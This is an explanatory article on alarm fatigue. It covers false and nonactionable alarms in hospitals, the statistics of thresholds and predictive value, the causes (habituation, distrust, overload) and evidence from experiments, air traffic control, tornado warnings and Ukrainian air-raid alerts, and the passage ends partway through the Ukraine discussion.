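# Alarm fatigue and habituation to routine warnings

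## What alarm fatigue is, and why most alarms are false

Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to alarms after they have dealt with many that needed no action. They respond more slowly or less often, and some stop responding. Most of the research comes from hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about alarm safety in 2013. The problem also occurs in industrial control rooms, air traffic control, public emergency warnings and computer security.

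On the evening of 13 May 2025, a 49-year-old woman's heart and breathing stopped while she was on a vital signs monitor in the resuscitation bay of the emergency department at the Alexandra Hospital in Redditch, England. The monitor's alarms went off, but nobody responded for about nine minutes, and doctors could not revive her. The coroner's report, *Lucy Phelan* (Reid, 2026), records that neglect contributed to her death. It raises alarm fatigue as a danger to future patients, because staff in a crowded department find it increasingly hard to react to the many kinds of alarm around them, but it does not attribute the nine-minute delay to alarm fatigue. In its reply, NHS England (2026) agreed that alarm fatigue is a recognised phenomenon.

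An alarm is a signal to someone that a condition may need a response. People who work in computing usually call it an "alert", and officials who address the public call it a "warning". The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for medical alarm systems (IEC, 2020) defines alarm fatigue as a situation in which "the presence of frequent alarm signals desensitizes an operator", who may then fail to notice an alarm, recognise it or act on it. This definition assumes that desensitization is the cause, but a nurse who still hears every alarm clearly may also respond late, choosing to finish another task first because nine of the last ten alarms were false.

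*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Many gave only a loose description, or none. The review's own working definition adds sensory overload and emotional strain, and applies only to health care. The studies also measure different things, which matters because a nurse can feel worn out by alarms and still answer them. Of the 27 methods the review counted, 16 were questionnaires and only six were observations or direct measurements, such as timing how long staff took to respond.

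A plainer definition of alarm fatigue works better for comparing hospitals with power plants and security teams. In this sense, alarm fatigue means responding more slowly or less often to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action, whatever the cause. One possible cause is habituation, the automatic weakening of a reaction to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. Distrust and overload are others. The term "cry-wolf effect" is narrower and refers only to a fall in response caused by experience of false alarms.

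### False alarms and true alarms that need no action

A false alarm reports a condition that is not present. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor signal and alarm from 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient set off 45% of these alarms, which makes the figure less representative of patients in general. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

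One of the false alarms was for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart and can stop it from pumping blood. The monitor picks up the heart's electrical signal through several leads, which view it from different angles. Six of the seven leads showed what looked like the dangerous rhythm, but the seventh showed an ordinary heartbeat, and the patient's blood pressure had not changed. Since the seventh lead did not use the electrode on the right arm, Drew and colleagues inferred that the other six had picked up arm movement from a right-handed patient doing something like brushing their teeth. The bedside screen does not normally display the seventh lead, so a nurse who glanced at the screen would have seen only what looked like ventricular tachycardia.

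A nonactionable alarm calls for no action, but it can be correct. The same monitors gave an alarm for ventricular tachycardia after six fast beats in a row, whereas the treatment guideline that Drew and colleagues cite reserves drugs for episodes of 30 seconds or more. After they excluded one patient whose implanted device ended every episode by itself, 168 true alarms for this rhythm remained, and 12 of those were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds. The other 93% were correct, but staff had no reason to treat the episodes.

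Under the IEC standard, an alarm is nonactionable if a panel of experts would agree that nobody needs to act within the time that the alarm's priority implies. This includes an alarm about a condition the nurse already knows of, however serious the condition. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) puts the actionable share of intensive-care alarms at less than 23%, based on earlier studies. Any such figure depends on what counts as an action. The IEC standard includes going to assess the patient, while the paper's own method for labelling alarms counts only interventions such as a change of medication or breathing support.

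A false alarm caused by tooth-brushing and a correct alarm for a short run of fast beats both make someone get up and look, but they need different remedies. Better signal processing could remove the first but not the second, because the monitor detected the fast beats correctly. Removing that alarm requires somebody to decide that the event does not deserve one.

### The four outcomes and the threshold

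Any device that sorts conditions into dangerous and safe can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Danger present | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Miss | Correct silence |

Engineers usually describe a detector by its hit rate, the share of dangerous events that set off an alarm, and its false alarm rate, the share of *safe* occasions that set one off. The 88.8% from San Francisco is the share of *alarms* that were false. People often confuse this with the false alarm rate, but a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% can still give mostly false alarms.

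Almost every detector measures something that varies by degree, such as heart rate or smoke density, and gives an alarm when the measurement crosses a threshold. Safe and dangerous conditions overlap on that scale, so no threshold avoids both false alarms and missed dangers, and a laxer one reduces false alarms but misses more dangers. At a San Francisco hospital, the alarm for a fast heart rate went off at 130 beats a minute. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm averaged 130 to 135 and set off 15,433 of these alarms during a six-day stay. Drew and colleagues point out that a threshold of 150 would have suited this patient. In someone else, the same setting would miss an important rise to 140.

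*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) uses signal detection theory, which treats two properties of a detector separately: how well its measurements distinguish danger from safety, and where its alarm threshold is set. Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or missed dangers but increases the other. Reducing both requires better information. The San Francisco monitors had such information available, yet they often reported that a heart had stopped when it had not. In 91% of the false alarms of this kind that Drew and colleagues analysed, a heartbeat was plainly visible in at least one lead.

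### Why designers accept false alarms

Suppose that a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, and that the evidence at some moment puts the chance of danger at p. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. Giving the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The alarm is worth giving whenever the first is larger, which works out as

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If missing a real problem is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should go off whenever the chance of a problem is above 1 in 101. It should therefore go off even when there is a 99% chance that nothing is wrong. Missing a cardiac arrest is probably more than 100 times as bad as making a nurse walk down the corridor for nothing.

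The risk of blame also encourages settings that reduce misses but produce more false alarms. When a device stays silent and a patient is injured, investigators can trace the injury to the missed alarm. A false alarm takes half a minute of staff time, which rarely appears in any record. As a result, heart monitors run at "high sensitivity at the expense of specificity", according to an earlier study quoted in *Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012), an account of a patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital. Sensitivity is the hit rate, and specificity is the share of safe occasions on which the device stays silent.

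Some false alarms result from how monitors are designed to detect heartbeats. When the lower chambers of the heart stop, the upper chambers may go on producing small electrical waves, and a monitor that counted these as heartbeats would miss the arrest. An American standard therefore requires monitors to ignore any wave below 0.15 millivolts. According to Drew and colleagues, manufacturers use a higher limit, such as 0.5 millivolts. This makes monitors less likely to miss a stopped heart, but it can also cause repeated false alarms for a patient whose heart is beating normally but gives a weak signal. The patient who accounted for 45% of the San Francisco alarms had such a signal in most leads.

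However, the cost calculation assumes that someone responds to every alarm. In *Adjusting Alerting Thresholds*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) argue that choosing a threshold as if the device acted alone can make the human decision worse. They give the example of a smoke alarm so sensitive that the household learns to ignore it and ends up at greater risk of fire. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an alarm detects 99% of fires and people heed it half the time, they respond to about 50% of fires. If a less sensitive alarm detects only 90% but people heed it 90% of the time, they respond to 81%. The right threshold therefore depends on how much people's response falls as false alarms accumulate, which has to be measured in experiments and field studies.

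### Predictive value

The predictive value of an alarm is the share of alarms that report a real event:

predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms).

Even an accurate monitor can give mostly false alarms when dangerous events are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangerous events and wrongly gives an alarm on 1% of safe checks, and one check in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 checks, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are safe, but 1% of these, or 999, also set off an alarm. Staff therefore hear 1,098 alarms, and the share that are real, called the predictive value, is 99 ÷ 1,098, or about 9%.

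The device produces mostly false alarms even though it is working correctly, because safe checks outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. A small error rate on the safe checks therefore produces more alarms than a nearly perfect hit rate on the dangerous ones. Raising the hit rate hardly helps, since a monitor that caught all 100 events would still have a predictive value of about 9%. Reducing false alarms tenfold, to 0.1% of safe checks, would leave about 100 of them beside the 99 real alarms and raise the predictive value to about 50%. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in roughly 9,000 safe checks.

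The frequency of dangerous events among all the occasions checked is called the base rate, and it matters as much as the quality of the device. With h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, the formula becomes

predictive value = h × b ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b)).

With the hit rate fixed at 99%, it gives these values:

| Base rate | Predictive value if 1% of safe checks set off an alarm | Predictive value if 0.1% do |
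|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

For rare events, a tenfold fall in the base rate cancels a tenfold improvement in the detector. A monitor that is useful among very sick patients will give mostly false alarms on a ward where few people deteriorate. Making a plant safer can also make its alarms less reliable. If their predictive value is already low, halving the number of dangerous faults while keeping the same detectors roughly halves that value.

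In the worked example, the monitor stayed silent 98,902 times and missed one event. As events become rarer, the monitor's silence becomes more reliable, even though a larger share of its alarms are false.

Manzey and colleagues point out that predictive value is also the figure operators can learn from experience, since those who respond to alarms find out, more or less accurately, how many were real. The hit rate and the false alarm rate are much harder to learn on the job, because nobody counts the thousands of times the device was correctly silent. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully describe a monitor as 99% accurate even though a nurse has found ten of its last eleven alarms to be false.

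Frequent checks also lead to more false alarms. A monitor that checks a patient every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day. If 1% of those checks wrongly set off an alarm, a patient in no danger would still have about 86 false alarms a day.

Better detectors will not remove the problem where the dangerous event is rare enough, and most alarm systems exist to catch rare disasters. The people who run these systems need to know why people respond less and how many alarms each person receives, though *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has yet established how closely that number is linked to alarm fatigue. They also have to decide which alarms should exist, prepare for hundreds arriving at once, and raise thresholds without missing real emergencies. Where warnings appear on a screen or arrive by the thousand, someone also has to design them so that people still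 read them, and sort them so that the most likely and most serious come first.

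## Why people stop responding: habituation, distrust and overload

A nurse may leave a monitor alarm unanswered because of habituation (no longer noticing the sound), distrust (hearing it but assuming it is false) or overload (believing it but being unable to leave another patient). People call all three alarm fatigue, although a new alarm sound might get the attention of a nurse who has stopped noticing the old one but would not help a nurse who is too busy to come.

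### Habituation

Psychologists define habituation as a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that isn't caused by tired senses or muscles. *Habituation to pain*, a review of studies of healthy people, takes this definition from a 2009 update of a list that Thompson and Spencer published in 1966. Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarizes the original nine points. The response usually shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, and it shrinks faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response tends to recover, but after several rounds of repetition and rest it fades sooner each time. A different stimulus, usually a strong one, can restore the response to the original stimulus, though this effect also weakens with repetition.

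Habituation to one sound carries over only partly to similar sounds, so a sufficiently different alarm should get a stronger reaction. Some effects of habituation last for weeks, and very intense stimuli may produce no visible decline in response, according to the 2009 update to the description of habituation quoted in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019).

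Much of the evidence behind the list came from studies of reflexes, such as a rat's startle or the leg movement of a cat after surgeons separated its spinal cord from its brain. The cat's spinal cord cannot judge whether a stimulus is worth reacting to, so habituation does not require any belief about the stimulus's reliability.

Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulated habituation with a model by the psychologist Allan Wagner. The model represents a stimulus in memory as a large set of elements, each of which is inactive, active or recovering. A stimulus can activate only the inactive elements, and the reaction depends on how many become active. Active elements then start recovering and return to inactivity slowly, so a stimulus repeated too soon has fewer elements to activate. In one simulation, the second presentation produced about half as much activity as the first. After a long enough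 pause, nearly all the elements are inactive again.

The model also explains why recovery is often incomplete the next day. The surroundings become associated with the stimulus, so being in them puts some of the stimulus's elements into the recovering state before it arrives. If the same thing happens with alarms, a nurse returning from a weekend off would still react less to them on the familiar ward than somewhere new.

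Deciding to walk to a bedside is very different from a reflex, so a nurse who no longer jumps at an alarm may still answer it. More direct evidence comes from brain imaging of people who repeatedly see on-screen warnings. Habituation probably affects whether people notice an alarm more than what they decide to do after noticing it.

### Distrust

People come to distrust alarms when most of the ones they answer turn out to be false, but a small sample can mislead them. If one alarm in ten is real, about 35% of nurses who answer ten alarms will find that all ten were false (0.9 to the tenth power). Some may conclude that the alarm is worthless. If they stop answering it, they no longer find out when an alarm is real, so they may go on distrusting a monitor after engineers have improved it.

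In *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Breznitz (1984) studied false alarms by threatening people with an electric shock. In one series of experiments, Breznitz gave participants three warnings in sequence and let them protect themselves at any time in the three minutes before the shock. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz reported that false alarms affected both fear and protective behaviour. People do not usually choose how afraid to be, so a false alarm may do more than change their deliberate estimate of the odds.

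In *Check or reject?*, von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues (2025) had people use a fire warning app for two weeks. False alarms reduced their trust in the app, their motivation and their intention to use it. These are attitudes, and someone who trusts an app less may still leave the building when it warns of a fire. Field studies have examined whether people also respond less.

### When ignoring an alarm is rational

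Let p be the predictive value of an alarm, B the benefit of answering a real one and C the cost of answering a false one. Answering brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worth answering when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C).

This has the same form as the designer's rule for setting a threshold, but the losses are those of the person who has to respond, and they change from minute to minute.

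Suppose reaching a patient in real trouble prevents 50 units of harm, and interrupting paperwork causes 1 unit whether the alarm is real or false. B is then 49, the harm prevented minus the harm from the interruption, and C is 1. If one alarm in ten is real, the expected benefit is 4.9 and the expected harm is 0.9, so the nurse should go. Now suppose the nurse is preparing a drug for another patient, and an interruption would cause 10 units of harm. B falls to 40 and C rises to 10. The expected benefit is 4 and the expected harm is 9, so the nurse should stay.

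The alarm and the nurse's opinion of it are the same in both cases, but the competing task raises the lowest predictive value at which the alarm is worth answering from 2% to 20%. A designer who sets the threshold with a quiet shift in mind may therefore give busy staff good reason to ignore the alarm.

The rule does not excuse every ignored alarm. If a real alarm means a cardiac arrest and a quick response prevents 1,000 units of harm, even the busy nurse should answer when the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. Someone who ignores such an alarm has probably underestimated that chance or failed to distinguish the alarm from less important ones.

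### What people do in the laboratory

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) tested how response times depend on predictive value, the proportion of warnings that are real. Participants did a tracking task while warnings arrived, with bonuses and penalties that encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses. They responded quickly when most warnings were real and mostly slowly when few were. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were still quick when 39% of warnings were real, but most were slow at 25%. At middle-to-low predictive values, response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow. A gradual weakening of attention would more likely have made everyone somewhat slower. Getty and colleagues judged the participants' strategies "essentially optimal" for the rewards on offer.

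In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task along with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

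When most alarms are false, matching leads to more errors than ignoring every alarm. If a quarter of alarms are true and a person responds to a quarter of all alarms at random, the person makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time but would miss every real event, which may be why people are reluctant to do it.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues covered a wider range of predictive values. In a simulated chemical plant, 56 students ordered supplies while a detector checked containers for faults. When a red light signalled a fault, the student had about five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. The detector had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40% in every group. Only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, from 5% to 81%, which changed the predictive value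 from 0.1 to 0.9. Students practised with a buzzer that marked their errors, and then the experimenters told them exactly how often the detector was right.

In the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of alarms at a predictive value of 0.1 and nearly all at 0.7 and above. The averages came from people who behaved very differently:

| Predictive value | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Answered some | Answered at least 90% |
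|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Of the 35 students whose alarms had a predictive value of 0.5 or below, 16 ignored almost all of them. At 0.1, the average response rate was 16%, and about half of that came from one student who answered every alarm. A hospital that measures only its average response rate could mistake a few people who ignore every alarm for a mild decline across the staff.

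Repetition alone cannot explain these results. Students saw about 72 alarms per 100 containers when the predictive value was 0.9 and 42 when it was 0.1, yet they answered far more of them at 0.9. The experimenters had also told everyone the odds, so students probably chose to ignore most of the alarms they left unanswered.

They were also often good choices under the experiment's rules. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so B and C were equal and the break-even predictive value was 0.5. Below that, ignoring every alarm earned the most points and left more time for ordering supplies. Outside the laboratory, a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that equal penalties may have encouraged students to ignore alarms. Answering an alarm was also unrealistically easy because it took only a few clicks.

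### When people can check an alarm

Many people who receive alarms can check other evidence before they act. A nurse can look at the heart trace, and a plant operator can read a second gauge. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, B the benefit of answering a true alarm, and C the loss from answering a false one. Suppose a check always reveals the truth, and the time and effort it takes amount to a loss of k. Checking is better than ignoring the alarm when p × B is more than k, and better than answering straight away when (1 − p) × C is more than k. A quick, easy check is therefore most useful when the alarm is neither almost always right nor almost always wrong.

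Manzey and colleagues expected to find this pattern in their second experiment, in which 80 students could check each alarm on a display that always gave the right answer. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order supplies. As expected, when 90% of alarms were true, students mostly responded without checking. But when only 10% were true, students still checked nearly all of them, and nobody ignored 90%. Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when 10% were true, but on only 82% when 70% were true, because those with the less reliable alarms checked more.

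The scoring does not explain this asymmetry. Before counting the lost time, checking gained an average of 0.4 points per alarm over ignoring at 0.1, and the same amount over answering directly at 0.9. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students may have thought a miss was worse in a chemical plant, whatever the scoring. People may also find it easier to accept a mistake made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

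The extra checking reduced the number of supply orders students completed. Students in the groups with predictive values of 0.5 or below completed about 61 on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

In the third experiment, with 60 students, each check took about 14 seconds and covered two measurements. Students checked slightly less often, but the pattern hardly changed, and only three of them ignored more than 80% of alarms. Being able to check alarms can keep people responding to ones they have good reason to distrust, even if checking takes some effort. However, the check in these experiments was always right, unlike the bedside screen during the tooth-brushing alarm in San Francisco.

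An earlier review by Bliss, which Manzey and colleagues cite, also found that people were less likely to adopt an all-or-none strategy when they could check alarms. At most 12% did so, compared with as many as 52% when they could not check.

### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

An alarm system also affects what people do when it is silent. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (taking no action when it is silent). False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed events should mainly reduce reliance. Meyer's participants adjusted only partly to how informative the warnings were, and kept responding to warnings that carried no information.

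Raising an alarm threshold can make people comply more with alarms but perform worse on other tasks. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) asked student pilots to steer while a system warned them of possible collisions. Lowering the system's threshold changed its errors from 10 false alarms and 10 misses per 80 aircraft to 16 false alarms and four misses. The pilots then complied less with the alarms, although 72% were still correct, compared with 78% at the higher threshold. But their steering improved. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted this improvement, reasoning that pilots who trust a system to catch most conflicts do not have to keep watching the traffic display themselves.

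People can be very sensitive to misses. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students hardly ever checked a green light when 98% of green lights were correct, but checked about 40% when 93% were correct. Changing an alarm threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore save less work than a manager expects if the change causes misses and staff start checking everything themselves.

The two kinds of behaviour may not be fully separate. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but they note that other researchers have found one, and that their own experiments were not designed to settle the question.

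### Overload

In the fourth experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave another 60 students a third task, exchanging coolant between tanks. Checking an alarm was as quick as in the second experiment, but at a predictive value of 0.1 the students now ignored most alarms. Three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. Checking remained the most common response at 0.3 and 0.5, but at 0.7 students mostly answered without checking.

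The extra task made each check more burdensome (a higher k in the rule), because the eight seconds it took now came out of the time for two other jobs. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), an earlier dissertation that also drew on 138 students, found that the difficulty of the main task and the urgency of the alarm both changed response rates, but only modestly.

Overload can also leave alarms unanswered even when people trust every one. If answering an alarm takes two minutes, one nurse can answer at most 30 an hour. If 40 real alarms arrive in that hour, at least ten have to wait or go unanswered.

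Delays become long well before that limit, because alarms do not arrive at even intervals. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, alarms arrive at random and one person answers them in order. The average wait is

u ÷ (1 − u) × the average time to answer one alarm,

where u is the share of the person's time that alarms take up. At 15 alarms an hour, u is 0.5 and an alarm waits two minutes on average. At 27 an hour, u is 0.9 and the average wait is 18 minutes. Real nurses take urgent alarms first and help one another, so the exact figures will differ, but a modest increase in alarms can still cause a large increase in delay when staff are already busy. It works in the other direction too. Removing a few false alarms an hour from an overloaded ward could speed up the response to real ones, even if nobody's trust in the monitors changes.

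### Telling the causes apart

The three causes depend on different features of an alarm system. Suppose 90% of alarms are false on each of two wards, but one ward gets ten alarms an hour and the other gets one. Staff on both wards have equal reason to distrust their alarms, but those on the first are at greater risk of habituation and overload.

To find the cause, a manager can change one feature and leave the others alone, but one change can affect more than one cause. A quiet week reduces the workload and also gives people a rest from the sound, so a better response afterwards could mean less overload or less habituation. Reducing other duties while keeping the number of alarms the same is a better test of overload, although distrustful staff may also respond more because they lose less by answering a false alarm when they have less to do. The clearest sign of overload is that people miss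 alarms they say they believe.

A new alarm sound can also mislead staff if they assume the monitor itself is new and more accurate. They need to know that only the sound has changed.

| Cause | What it predicts | How to tell it from the others | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People notice a signal less as it repeats. Their reaction partly recovers after a break. | Change the sound or appearance, keep the detector the same and tell staff so. Response improves at once. | Repeat the signal less often. Make important alarms distinct, and use novelty sparingly because its effect also fades. |
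| Distrust | Response follows the share of alarms that people think are real, even when they notice every alarm and have time to answer. | Ask staff what share is real. Then improve the detector, keep the signal and the number of alarms the same, and let staff see the results. Response improves as their estimates rise. | Raise the predictive value, give people a quick and reliable way to check, and show them when the system has improved. |
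| Overload | Response falls when alarms coincide or other work builds up. People also miss alarms they believe. | Take away other duties, or add a second person, while the alarms stay the same. Response to trusted alarms improves. | Remove alarms that need no action, add staff or reduce other work, and mark which alarms to answer first. |

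## Whether false alarms reduce response outside the laboratory

In the laboratory, people answer fewer alarms when more of them are false. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of air traffic controllers and people who receive tornado warnings. In Ukraine, response to air-raid alerts fell within months, but false alarms may not have been the reason.

The question is hard to study because nobody assigns false alarms to places at random, and places that get many of them may differ in wealth, housing and weather. Researchers often can't observe the response directly, so they infer it from death tolls, radar tracks, phone locations or people's memories.

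### Air traffic controllers

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five control facilities. The tracks were used to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how soon it did so and whether the two aircraft came too close.

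Of these alerts, 47% were false, but the controllers did not show the decline seen in the laboratory. Facilities with a larger share of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more aircraft that came too close. But the comparison covers only five facilities. A correlation across five points has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so Wickens and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect.

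Air traffic controllers may be protected from the effects of false alarms because they watch the aircraft themselves and often act before the alert. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) used voice recordings to determine what controllers did, and when, in 607 conflict alerts from American facilities. The Federal Aviation Administration had asked for the research after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts.

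Air traffic controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports, or to 44% at facilities that handle aircraft near airports. None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, such as letting aircraft get too close, so these figures do not necessarily indicate severe alarm fatigue. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of the alerts were so brief that the controller must already have dealt with the problem, or it had resolved itself.

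Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. This is much higher than the 47% that Wickens and colleagues counted as false, because a correct alert is also useless if the controller has already told one of the pilots to climb.

Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that so many unnecessary alerts could desensitize controllers, but they did not measure whether this had happened. At least 267 of the 607 conflict alerts (44%) went unanswered. They found no errors in these cases, but that is still consistent with a true error rate of about 1%.

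A West African system had a much higher share of false alerts. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts from 11 months of 2023 and found only two valid. In 229 cases the system had treated one aircraft as two because radar and the aircraft's own broadcasts gave slightly different positions.

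In a survey of 26 controllers, 27% said they simply inhibited these alerts, while the others said they analysed each one before acknowledging it. There were no recorded incidents, and Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers may have relied on other, more accurate alerts. But the sample included only two true alerts, too few to estimate how often these controllers would miss one. The controllers had good reason to distrust the alerts, but the alarm load was small, at less than one a day.

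### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false, which usually means that no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in effect. Forecasters call this share the false alarm ratio, which is one minus the predictive value.

Simmons and Sutter (2009) provide the best-known field evidence for a cry-wolf effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and how early the warning came. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly a typical difference from the average, was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

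Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but Simmons and Sutter had no data on whether people took shelter. Cho and Kurdzo (2019) also note in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* that the false alarm ratio varies with the time of day, population density and how often tornadoes occur. Some of these factors could also affect deaths, and a regression can remove their influence only if they are measured well.

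For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done during 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month of the event. Fewer people had acted in counties with higher false alarm ratios. According to their regression coefficients, a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

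The people interviewed had little idea what the ratio was. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. Their ratings did not predict whether they acted. People may learn from false alarms without being able to say how common they are, but other differences between the counties could also explain the result.

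Only 11% of the households that Trainor and colleagues tried to reach took part. More seriously, the 804 participants lived in only 17 areas, so a few unusual counties could have produced the result. The false-alarm ratio also included warnings from the year of the storm. A real tornado lowers the county's ratio and gives people a visible reason to shelter, so lower ratios and sheltering could be linked even if nobody learned from earlier false alarms. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" in interpreting the finding.

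Four years later, a larger study found no such link. For *Cry Wolf Effect*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people online in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to five years of warning records for their counties. The false alarm ratio averaged about 87%, but respondents guessed 39% on average, and their guesses barely correlated with the actual ratios. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted after a past tornado alert.

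The sample was large enough to rule out a large effect. Based on the published odds ratios and p-values, a false alarm ratio ten points higher could have lowered the odds of acting by about 6% at most, compared with 18% in the telephone interviews. However, Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of a past tornado, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent, known event. Many of the ratios were also very high. For about 30% of respondents, every warning in their county over the five years had been false, so Lim and colleagues were often comparing high ratios with slightly higher ones.

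Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking action. Perhaps people who go to the basement after every warning are more likely to notice when nothing happens. An earlier survey that they cite, by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke, found the opposite association.

The National Weather Service does not tell people when a warning was false, so it isn't surprising that they misjudge the ratio. They also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the telephone interviews, 41% described it as a reasonable prediction that did not come true, 35% as a warning given without good reason, and 7% as a siren test or malfunction.

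False tornado warnings may not annoy people very much. Respondents to online surveys said they felt more relief and gratitude when a warning turned out to be false. Asked how false alarms would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess them. These are stated intentions, which may not match what people do when the next warning comes.

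Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places, although the stakes are lower. Both sides of the dispute cite a weather-warning experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015). Lim and colleagues cite it as showing that fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, list it among the studies that found a cry-wolf effect. They also report that people complied less when LeClerc and Joslyn reduced false alarms but increased misses, which is the trade-off a forecaster makes by raising the threshold for issuing a warning.

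Hembach-Stunden and colleagues ran an online experiment with members of the British public. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants saw a forecast of extreme weather and decided how many points to spend on protection. For the first nine seasons, one group received warnings that were correct about 72% of the time, and another received warnings that were correct about 43% of the time. In the tenth season, everyone had the more accurate forecast system. People who had experienced more false alarms spent less on protection when they received a warning, but the probability stated in the forecast had a much larger effect. Decisions about points in a game are weak evidence of how people respond when a tornado threatens their house, but the experiment does show that false alarms alone can weaken a response.

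### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

After Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukrainians received air-raid alerts through a phone app as well as sirens and social media. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) combined 3,256 alerts between March and September 2022 with location data from 17 million phones. They measured how far phones moved each minute, from ten minutes before each alert to 30 minutes after. Movement rose sharply after alerts, but the increase was much smaller from July to September than in the first months.

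This would not be a problem if people had found better shelter nearby. To test whether they had, Van Dijcke and colleagues looked at changes in the phones' altitude. In March and April, phones moved downwards after an alert, which fits people going underground, but later their altitude hardly changed. But phones often lose their satellite signal underground, so this test may miss some people in deep shelters.

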